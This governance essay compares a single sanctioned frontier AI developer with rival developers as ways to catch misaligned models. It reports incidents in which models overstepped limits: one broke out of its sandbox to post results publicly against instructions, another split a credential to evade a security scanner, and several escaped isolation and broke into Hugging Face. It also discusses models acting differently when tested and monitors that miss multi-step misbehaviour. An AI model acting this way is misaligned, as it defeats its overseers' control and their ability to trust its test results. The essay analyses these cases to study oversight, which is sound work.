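# One Sanctioned AI Developer or Many Rivals: Which Is Better at Catching Misaligned AI?

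## What is being compared, and what it takes to catch a misaligned model

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They compete for customers and computing power, and each largely decides for itself how long to test a new model and what to do if a test goes badly. One proposal for making this safer is to have a single sanctioned developer, the only organisation that law or treaty would allow to train such models. It could take its time because it would have no domestic competitor to race against, and one body could order it to stop. The opposite view is that rival developers under independent ownership and management are a safeguard, because each has the skill and the motive to find fault with the others' work.

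The dispute involves many questions, including who would hold power over a single developer. A narrower question, which is easier to study, is which arrangement is more likely to catch a misaligned system before it does serious harm. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend and would not accept. This includes models that cheat on a task or work around a restriction, as well as models with secret plans.

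### An example

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work unattended for very long stretches. Staff set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have blocked outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, got through, and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea and went on to use it.

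The damage was slight, but the case is instructive because earlier models had given up at the same obstacle and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. On another task, the same model split a login credential into pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Many of OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of actions that each looked acceptable.

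OpenAI suspended access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run of actions and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and it judged the remaining misses low severity. OpenAI then resumed limited internal use.

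### The five steps

One company did all of that by itself, which hides how many separate things had to go right. Catching a misaligned model takes five steps:

1. Someone suspects a fault.
2. Someone has access to the model, in the version that has the fault.
3. Someone runs a test that would show the fault.
4. Whoever finds it tells the people who need to know.
5. Someone with authority acts, for example by pausing the model or retraining it.

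A failure at any step can undo good work at the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models escaped their isolated environment in July 2026, during internal tests of hacking skill, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, when an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what those signs meant. They fixed the immediate security holes, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's investigators did not connect it to their own models until 20 July.

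So for several weeks people inside OpenAI had both access and evidence, but the information did not reach those who could have used it. The victim of the intrusion, not a competing developer, was the first to disclose it publicly. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the main model responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. OpenAI had removed or reduced the models' guardrails for these tests (Fortune, 2026), so the episode is better evidence of how a warning can get lost than of how its products behave with customers.

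Insiders and outsiders differ most in their access to models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models it did not build, argues that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the developer is already using the model inside the company. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. It is moving into that role itself, so it has a stake in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face intrusion supports its argument about timing, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the intrusion, and a test tied to a public release would never have reached it.

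Competitors usually have even less access. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran their safety tests on each other's publicly released models (OpenAI, 2025). Governments cannot count on access either. Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Yet Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though many questions remain open about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

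Access to a model does not determine what a tester will find, so getting access and running a revealing test are separate steps. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) takes its title from that distinction.

Developers that find misalignment in a model can mostly choose whether to tell others. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out a voluntary framework for how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. OpenAI released it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months.

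### How developers test models, and how models notice

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, divides the work into three methods.

Fixed tests give each new model the same set of situations and score its responses. They suit risks that the developer already knows about. Monitoring means watching what a model does during training and use, often with a second AI system that reads the model's actions and written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. In an adversarial audit, testers try one approach after another to make the model misbehave. In the speedrun case, fixed tests missed the behaviour and monitoring during use revealed it, which shows why a developer would want more than fixed tests.

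Testing of any kind is also harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how a model could exploit this by underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities or by presenting itself as safer and more cooperative than it is. In its discussion of fixed tests, OpenAI considers both this problem and whether test results carry over to real use.

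The best figures on how common this is come from Anthropic and are reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic's reviewers examined audit transcripts with tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For three earlier Claude models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much, so readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

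Two studies from November 2026 tested the effect on behaviour, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The study took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

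Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved the results a good deal if the stated purpose was correct, and worsened them a good deal if it was wrong.

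The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because peralice's added line told the model that the test measured behaviour, as well as announcing the test. On this reading, a model responds to its guess about what the testers want, so its score can mislead in either direction. This matters for any plan that relies on having more testers. If all the testers use scenarios that lead a model to the same guess, they may all miss the same fault for the same reason (a shared blind spot), and adding another tester of that kind will not help.

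### From one developer to many

The single sanctioned developer is at one end of the range, and it could take at least three forms. It could be a private company with an exclusive licence, which would leave the government free to check it from outside. It could be a state project, in which case the government would be overseeing its own work. Or it could be an international project under a treaty that entitles several governments to inspect it.

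They also differ in how much racing they would remove. Racing means moving faster or testing less than a developer otherwise would because a competitor might get ahead. A national project would end racing only among that country's own developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western developers but cannot say whether racing with China would rise or fall, since China might speed up in response.

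Further along the range, a few developers would hold licences and answer to a common supervisor with the power to inspect them and halt their work. Open competition is at the far end, where anyone with enough money and chips may train a frontier model. A hybrid that doesn't fit neatly on this range is a single project with separate teams that use different methods and are free to criticise each other. It has one owner but, if the design works, several teams checking its models. Conversely, a market can have many developers but almost nobody outside each company able to examine its newest model. The number of developers therefore differs from the number of people able to check a given model, and much of the argument depends on how closely the two are related.

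### Where things stand in December 2026

No country has a single sanctioned frontier developer, and there is no international one. The world is much nearer to open competition. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, which are close in capability.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, trail them. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates of the Chinese lag are longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now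 just 4 months behind* reports a four-month figure from the software organisation Mozilla, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and other restrictions.

These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and both of the OpenAI episodes above involved unreleased models. Outside researchers therefore have the most access to models some months behind the frontier, which any competent researcher can examine in detail, and the least access to the newest ones. Other companies' models may soon have the same faults, since OpenAI expects many of them, including open ones, to match the abilities that its own showed in July.

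More developers should mean more people who can recognize a fault and have a reason to look for one. Forethought lists as a drawback of a single project that fewer actors would have the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. But a rival that suspects a fault in an unreleased model may have no way to test for it. Competition may also make it harder for a developer to act on what a test shows. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argues in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. OpenAI did pause a model and delay training runs while rivals were close behind, though nobody can say whether it would have stopped sooner, or for longer, without them. At which of the five steps does having more developers help, and at which does it hurt?

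## The case for one developer

Supporters of a single developer answer that competition does the most harm when someone needs time to test a model or has to act on a bad result. The fullest statement of their view is Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban everyone else from developing it. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would not be affected.

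### Why checking a finished model comes too late

Many proposals for governing AI rely on auditing models after developers have built them. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, because a system might gain abilities quickly during training. They point out that governments do not wait for someone to build a biological weapon before controlling it. They argue that to step in early enough, overseers would have to watch training constantly and be able to abort it at signs of dangerous abilities. They conclude that all advanced AI development should take place in one tightly controlled facility, with a moratorium everywhere else.

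The Hugging Face intrusion supports the point about timing, but constant oversight does not by itself require a monopoly. Embedded evaluators of the kind Apollo Research proposes could watch training at several companies at once. However, if overseers halt a promising run at one of three rival companies, the other two can carry on with something similar. Under a monopoly, there would be no rival to do so. The argument for a monopoly is therefore stronger when it comes to acting on faults than noticing them.

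The ban would limit the computing power used to train models outside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a maximum of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) per training run. Cloud-computing companies already track the size of their customers' jobs, so governments could require them to block any that exceed the limit. Member countries would also monitor the supply of specialised chips and withhold them from countries that did not comply. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) adds a lower threshold, above which companies could train models only under regulation.

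Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the limit would have to fall as better training methods let smaller runs produce more capable models. Their figure is also out of date. Miotti and Wasil described it as around the size of ChatGPT, and frontier developers now train far above it. A consortium founded today would start with much more capable models than its designers had in mind.

### Stopping when safety is not shown

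MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, and rework them so that people could understand how they work and set firm limits on what they can do. It would first try to build a provably safe model that matched existing abilities. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable models; otherwise, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

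This reverses the usual burden of proof. Under responsible scaling policies, companies' voluntary commitments to test for dangerous abilities as their models improve, work continues unless a test reveals a danger. Miotti and Wasil object that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. They also object that a company may drop its commitments if it thinks a competitor is creating an unacceptable risk. Under MAGIC, a lack of evidence that a model is safe would be a reason to stop. This is an advantage when models can recognise tests, because good behaviour in a test would not be enough to let the work continue, but only if the people judging the evidence know how little such behaviour proves.

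Miotti and Wasil would also give MAGIC an emergency system with three parts: detection, an alarm that reaches the right officials, and a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model. Regulators would hold drills to find out how long a halt takes. At OpenAI, a team detected the warning signs in May 2026, but the alarm step failed.

Deciding what counts as proof would be difficult. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands the internal computations of current models, and that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they hope for. If applied strictly, their rule might keep MAGIC at its first stage for many years. They would accept that, but the governments paying for the project might press for an easier standard.

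They argue that competition makes it harder to find safer designs, because such designs are less capable. Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more useful and easier to sell. A developer that holds back will lose customers to one that doesn't, so the market favours the less safe system. One safer design they describe is a "cognitive emulation", which would copy human-like reasoning so that people could predict its limits. They concede that it could not compete with an ordinary model trained on more computing power.

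If they are right, competition could keep off the market the designs whose faults are easiest to see, no matter how many people tested the others. But the argument depends on such designs working. If they don't, a single developer would have the same opaque models that rival developers would, and would have to test them in the same ways.

### The Island and *A Narrow Path*

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, had described a similar arrangement a few months earlier. His April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, offered a thought experiment called the Island, in which experts would work on the most powerful AI in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results "off-island" until they were provably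 safe. His precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which he saw as a way to remove the profit motive from potentially dangerous research. Hogarth, who owned a small stake in Anthropic, wrote that the company was in the same race as the others despite investing heavily in alignment.

Miotti, who founded the nonprofit ControlAI, later helped write *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. Countries would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing the ban, and finally develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control. Miotti described an international laboratory called GUARD in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. GUARD could do research too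 advanced for private companies, and member countries would share the benefits once it had shown its work to be safe.

GUARD's monopoly is narrower than MAGIC's, since the 20-year ban would cover superintelligence built by anyone. Its main purpose is also different. Miotti presented the laboratory chiefly as a reason for countries to join and stay in, because they would work on a joint project instead of competing. The hope of catching faults rests more on the plan's third phase, in which scientists would learn to measure intelligence well enough to predict what a system could do before anyone built it.

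The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests allowing very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory, and prohibiting AI that poses an extreme risk until there are sufficient safeguards. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes concentrating most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities, where an international organisation could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to chips and models. Individual states could also intervene, partly to prevent the organisation from becoming tyrannical.

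Some people who share these fears would authorise no developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would halt dangerous development for everyone. MIRI argues that current training methods do not produce AI agents that people could trust not to take power from them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares four courses for AI governance and describes a global halt in the most detail. Miotti himself emphasised prohibition in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

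MIRI's position raises the question of why even a single institution like MAGIC should be allowed to train very powerful models if nobody can show that they are safe. *Taking control* answers that somebody has to study powerful systems to learn how to control them, and that a single secure body without competitors is the least dangerous place to do it. Whether that is a good answer depends on how much researchers could learn from smaller models.

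### What one project would gain

Five separate arguments for a single developer run through these proposals, and they do not all have the same strength.

**Time.** A sole developer that found something strange in a model could investigate for months without losing its lead. After the speedrun incident, it could have added a long search for the same behaviour in other kinds of task before letting staff use the model again. This is probably the strongest of the five arguments, though its value depends on how much competition shortens testing and whether the developer would use the extra time.

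A single developer would pool safety researchers, computing power and records of past incidents. Hogarth reported that in 2021 fewer than 100 people worked on alignment across the core AGI laboratories, making up about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. He complained that such talented people were competing instead of collaborating, and urged the companies to coordinate closely or merge. OpenAI's charter already expressed a willingness to "merge and assist". A merged project could test each new model for every fault that anyone had found in an earlier one, whereas such testing now depends largely on what each company decides to publish.

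Those staffing figures are old, but any shortage of skilled people or chips would still favour pooling. However, MAGIC's security rules would undo part of the gain. Hausenloy and colleagues want its scientists to work in separate compartments, under non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. A researcher might then be unable to learn what a colleague in another compartment had seen. OpenAI's May warning got lost within the company even without such rules. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

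A company has a motive to hide a serious fault because revealing it may drive away customers and investors. A laboratory that sells nothing would lack this commercial motive, which is why Hogarth cites CERN. It would still have a budget and a reputation to protect, and bad news might embarrass its political backers. The commercial motive could also return. A reader's comment on *A Narrow Path* suggests that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, partly to make the plan more attractive to industry.

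**One set of models.** With a single developer, inspectors would have fewer systems to learn and could reach all of them, including those unknown to outsiders. Today they would need separate access to each company's unreleased models. Each additional project also adds a chance for something to go badly wrong. Having one developer would help with access more than with testing, since an inspector who uses the wrong test will miss the fault however many models there are.

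With a single developer, one order would be enough to stop a dangerous system from being deployed. With several, a company that had learned to control its own systems couldn't keep the others from deploying dangerous ones, a problem Miotti raised on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. It would have even less influence over companies in other countries. But if the person who could give the order to a single developer refused, no other developer would be left to set a more cautious example.

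### Projects with other aims

These arguments assume that the project exists to make AI safe. Several calls for a single or merged project have other aims.

The best-known American proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with a role for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the aim was to surpass anything China had created. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, according to a forum post quoting his remarks.

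The commission may not have wanted a single developer, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* says the plan would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding. That could leave several companies in business, with more money and more reason to hurry.

Even a true national monopoly would lack MAGIC's main advantage if its purpose were to beat China. MAGIC could pause without falling behind because it would have no rivals, but a national project would lose part of its lead with each month it spent investigating a suspicious result. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, which leaves little time to find the cause of a serious fault, fix it and check the repair. Pooled computing power could also speed up the project, and officials who had won its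 funding by warning about China would find it awkward to ask for a halt.

Proposals that include allies may ease this problem. The commission sought American primacy, whereas Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Belfield thinks it could be safer and less adversarial than a project led by big technology companies or a single state, though the institutions might take years or decades to build. The partnership would still exclude China unless a wider agreement covered them both.

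Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* concludes that most of the gains would come from an international project that has a monopoly, in law or in practice, and that keeps the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a tentative case for several democratic governments to lead the first AGI project, because that project might become so powerful that it effectively governed the world, and a company's board is not designed for that. These arguments are about who should hold power, and they don't establish whether a government-led project would be better at noticing that its model was misaligned.

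Pooling also need not end in a monopoly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges a group of "bridge powers" to build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty, security and economies. If they succeeded, there would be one more frontier developer. UN Today describes governments as considering "soft nationalization" of frontier AI, a term that could include state control over several companies that continue to compete.

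### Would a monopolist use the time?

Even if the race did stop, the case for one developer depends on the monopolist using its spare time to look for faults, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

Rivalry is only one reason people hurry. Hogarth thought that AI leaders also wanted to be remembered and to bring about the good they expected from AGI. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the "glitter" of nuclear weapons was irresistible to a scientist. A monopoly would leave that attraction in place. Governments would also have reasons to hurry. Hausenloy and colleagues hope to persuade countries to join MAGIC by offering them a share in medical breakthroughs and, later, in enormous economic gains. Countries that had given up their own AI industries for those benefits would want them soon.

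A sealed facility might also have trouble finding some faults, however hard its staff looked. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. They cite this to show how poorly developers understand their models, but it also suggests that an isolated laboratory would miss things that ordinary users come across, at least until it produced the better science it was set up for.

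The best reply is MAGIC's stopping rule. If the project could not continue without positive evidence of safety, neglecting the search for misalignment would halt progress, and an impatient government would have a reason to pay for testing. The rule would create this incentive only if someone other than the builders judged the evidence. Miotti and Wasil give that judgement to MAGIC's researchers and world leaders, who would be the people most invested in the project's success.

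Supporters can take some encouragement from the Manhattan Project, a secret government project that looked for a catastrophic fault even in wartime. Hogarth recounts that its scientists took seriously the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and that Emil Konopinski and others showed before the first test that this was almost impossible. But nuclear physics was mature enough for them to find an answer. Hogarth tells the story to argue that large language models are still in a pre-scientific period, in which nobody can do the equivalent calculation.

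In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the American government should run such a project, but considers what would make one look for problems and act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project would aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and warns that a careless one could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. The report therefore recommends regular reporting on dangerous abilities, and a separate team for each line of safety research because nobody knows which will succeed. Both technical staff and leaders would be able to trigger an emergency pause, and a channel for dissent would have to resolve complaints as well as record them.

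A single project would also have to choose when to test its models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) doubled, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's sixfold. A single project could lengthen its interval without looking lax compared with another developer. Hastings-Woodhouse would give decisions such as whether to train a new model to a board of technical experts with binding authority. Congress would have to grant the board that authority, quite possibly over the objections of an administration that had started the project to win.

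## The case for many rival developers

Supporters of rivalry worry that a single project would grow lax. They think developers take more care when equally skilled outsiders could embarrass them. A monopoly would remove that pressure by hiring those outsiders or putting them out of work.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the fullest version of this argument in their Forethought paper on a single Western AGI project, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They call it a rough research note and hedge most of its conclusions.

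### What competitors have reason to do

Hadshar and Davidson think competition can lead developers to compete on safety, which many people call a race to the top, though they accept that it can also lead developers to neglect safety. A developer has a motive to scrutinise its competitors' systems, since their faults make its own products look better. It may publish technical safety research to seem more responsible than its rivals. It may also build safer systems to win customers, if customers want them and can tell which systems are safer.

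If rival developers examined each other's models, more skilled people might suspect a fault and test for it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's released models in 2025. Published research also gives everyone better tests, but a company that publishes to look responsible has little reason to include the result that makes it look worst.

Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to covertly serve a particular person or group. A secret loyalty is deliberate, unlike ordinary misalignment, but both would be hard to find because the model could behave normally until it had a chance to act on its hidden aim. Forethought thinks a single project could probably install a secret loyalty more easily without detection, because fewer independent experts could expose it. The experts inside the project might report to the person who installed it.

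A single project could have its own checks, such as a duty to publish its risk analyses. Forethought considers these less reliable than competitors because they would depend on policies the project could reverse once it was powerful. Forethought also expects a single project to be closer to the American government, because the government's leaders would not have to divide their limited attention among several developers. The government would then be less independent of the project it was supposed to check.

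Forethought compares a single project with several that the government regulates to reduce racing, so it is not defending unregulated competition. It also notes that teams within one project might race each other.

### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess is that centralising is probably bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power and could even lead to a permanent dictatorship. Forethought says centralising could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from people, depending on how China responded and how much harm racing among Western companies would do. It guesses that centralising would not greatly reduce that risk. The paper also gives reasons why a monopoly might miss faults, but its verdict does not depend on them.

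Two of the judgements behind that verdict are easy to dispute. Forethought thinks governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing, but says it may be wrong about this. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. It has not modelled the trade-off between that risk and concentrated power. Someone who put the chance at 50% could agree with Forethought about dictatorship and still choose whichever arrangement caught more faults.

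Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, the law could limit a single project to safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Those companies would have the skill and access to notice something odd, although they would still not see the newest model.

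### When the centre makes the mistake

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a dominant AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts whoever holds it. The essay is deliberately one-sided, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that having several developers may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Most people and organisations, in this account, behave well partly because others can reward or punish them. Cotton-Barratt argues that a sufficiently powerful organisation no longer depends on others in this way, and that people begin to hide bad news from its leaders, who end up with a distorted picture of the world and may miss warnings.

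Competition does not guarantee that warnings arrive, since OpenAI had strong competitors when its May 2026 warning got lost. If Cotton-Barratt is right, the problem would be worse in an organisation without competitors.

Cotton-Barratt thinks even three projects would help a good deal. They would compete to sell their services, which would give customers enough bargaining power to demand strong evidence that a model had no secret loyalty and posed no unreasonable risk. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. The situation in December 2026 is close to this. Cotton-Barratt's main worry is collusion. For misalignment, even a tacit agreement not to publicise each other's faults would remove most of the benefit.

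Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, objected to MAGIC in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that if the consortium built superintelligent AI, it could easily become a minimal world government, and that people do not trust any particular institution with that much power. In nine small Twitter polls, he asked whether people preferred a monopoly with a ten-year head start or a ten-year delay for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. The polls are weak evidence of wider public opinion, and they show opposition to a monopoly more than support for competition, which was not one of the options.

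Buterin returned to the subject in *d/acc* (2025). The name refers to building technologies that protect people without giving more power to central authorities. He favours this approach partly because those authorities are often the source of the risk. He cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. That delay didn't require bad intentions, and a single AI project could be just as slow to give up a mistaken belief about its own model. The project's mistake could also be harder to correct, because outside scientists could study the virus for themselves but would need the project's permission to study its model.

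He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces, and companies that work closely with them, from any safety rules they pass. A national AGI project would be an obvious candidate.

### Comparing models and methods

People can also learn from comparing several developers' models, a benefit Forethought says little about. In peralice's test, Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, which looks like an improvement on its predecessor's 57%. If a competitor's model took the shortcut in only 3% of runs, the same result would look alarming, and Claude's developer would have to explain the difference. A single developer could compare a new model only with its own earlier ones, which might have the same fault for the same reason.

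Comparing rival developers' models is a good way to find a fault that one model has and the others lack. If every model has the fault, it will look normal.

Rival developers may also try different ways of aligning a model at the same time, which is valuable when nobody knows what will work. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) bring together research on why varied groups often solve hard problems better than the best individual. People with different methods search more of the possible answers, and one person can often make progress where another is stuck. Some members can also be cautious while others pursue unlikely ideas, and it is hard for one person to do both.

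Varied groups are also slower to settle on a wrong answer. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of peptic ulcers, which most researchers blamed on stomach acid. After a 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, research into a bacterial cause almost stopped. A few dissenters kept going, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. Similarly, an AI developer could decide too early that a training method had stopped its models from deceiving people. Its staff might then stop checking for deception, but a competitor that had never adopted the method would have no reason to do the same.

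However, Singer and Garzino Demo write about teams of AI agents making discoveries, not about rival companies or safety testing. The benefits they describe come from variety in methods, which separate ownership does not ensure. They also give a reason to expect less variety from competition, since companies all want to top the same public leaderboards and so pursue much the same goal. Evidence is needed to show whether rival developers' methods really differ. A single project could also assign different methods to different teams, and Yoshua Bengio has proposed a network of laboratories that would keep some of this variety without commercial competition.

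### Staff who can leave

An employee who finds a fault and gets no response from managers can resign and, if there are other frontier developers, continue the same work at one of them. The first company then loses someone who is hard to replace. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on aligning highly capable systems, resigned, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic later that month.

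Staff who leave for a rival usually cannot take confidential evidence with them, but they know what kind of fault to look for and can test their new employer's models for it. Under a monopoly, resigning would mean giving up frontier work. A scientist who left MAGIC and then described the problem might also go to prison. Managers would have less reason to listen to staff who could not move to a rival.

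The threat of leaving gives staff bargaining power that they can use for any purpose. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, employees threatened to quit en masse, and he got his job back. Buterin sees this mainly as a failure of the board, which made a major decision based on secret information and would not explain it. But the board was also supposed to be able to restrain the company if it became dangerous, and the staff used their bargaining power against the board.

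Resignations can also leave a careless company worse off. If its most worried researchers all move to the most careful company, it loses the people most likely to find its next fault.

### Showing that a safer method is affordable

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the market favours less safe systems because safeguards make a product less useful. Supporters of rivalry can answer that nobody knows what a safeguard costs until a company tries to sell a model with it. If one company put a monitor like the one OpenAI added after the speedrun incident on all its agents and kept its customers, its rivals could no longer say that doing the same would put them out of business. Regulators could point to that company and require the others to match it.

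With only one developer, overseers would have only its own estimate of how much a safeguard would slow the project. If the developer said a year, they could not point to a competitor that had added the same safeguard in a month.

One careful developer might also produce evidence that changes how the others behave. Suppose it ran an experiment showing convincingly that ordinary training methods tend to produce models that seek power. Researchers at every other company would have a strong reason to check their own models, and governments would have a reason to insist that they do. A monopolist could run the same experiment, but if it chose not to, the idea might go untested.

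This argument works for safeguards that do little harm to a company's business, or that the company can refine to that point. If a safeguard makes a model noticeably worse, the company that tries it will lose customers and confirm fears that the safeguard is bad for business. A developer that finds a way to avoid this harm may also keep its method secret as a commercial advantage, and its competitors would know only that such a method exists. Even if the developer published it, a competitor might ignore it unless customers or regulators insisted.

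### What buyers can see

Customers can reward a safer model only if they can recognise one, and they mostly judge by ordinary use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release, after users complained that the model flattered them. A model that served customers well and misbehaved only when it had a chance to gain something important would attract no such complaints. If it could also tell when it was being tested, it might score better than a more honest competitor. The market could then reward only visible safety, and developers might move researchers from finding hidden faults to fixing annoying ones. Some buyers will even accept a visible fault, such as occasional lying, if the model is better at the job.

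Supporters of rivalry can reply that buyers do not have to judge for themselves whether a model is safe. Very few people can tell whether a medicine is safe, but millions rely on the few who can, and customers could rely on a regulator or a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute in the same way. Customers would also have a selfish reason to care, because a business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts does not want the agent to steal from it, even rarely. If researchers had published several cases of models carrying out harmful plans in the laboratory, customers might ask for reassurance about models that had never caused them any trouble.

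Buterin's proposals on liability would strengthen that motive. He would prefer to make users liable for the harm their AI systems cause, so that users would demand assurances from developers before buying. Because some users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he would also accept liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. To encourage better security, he also suggests making computer owners liable if an AI system takes over their machines while causing a catastrophe. That last rule could backfire. Hugging Face was the first to disclose July's intrusion, and under this rule a company in its position would have a reason to keep quiet.

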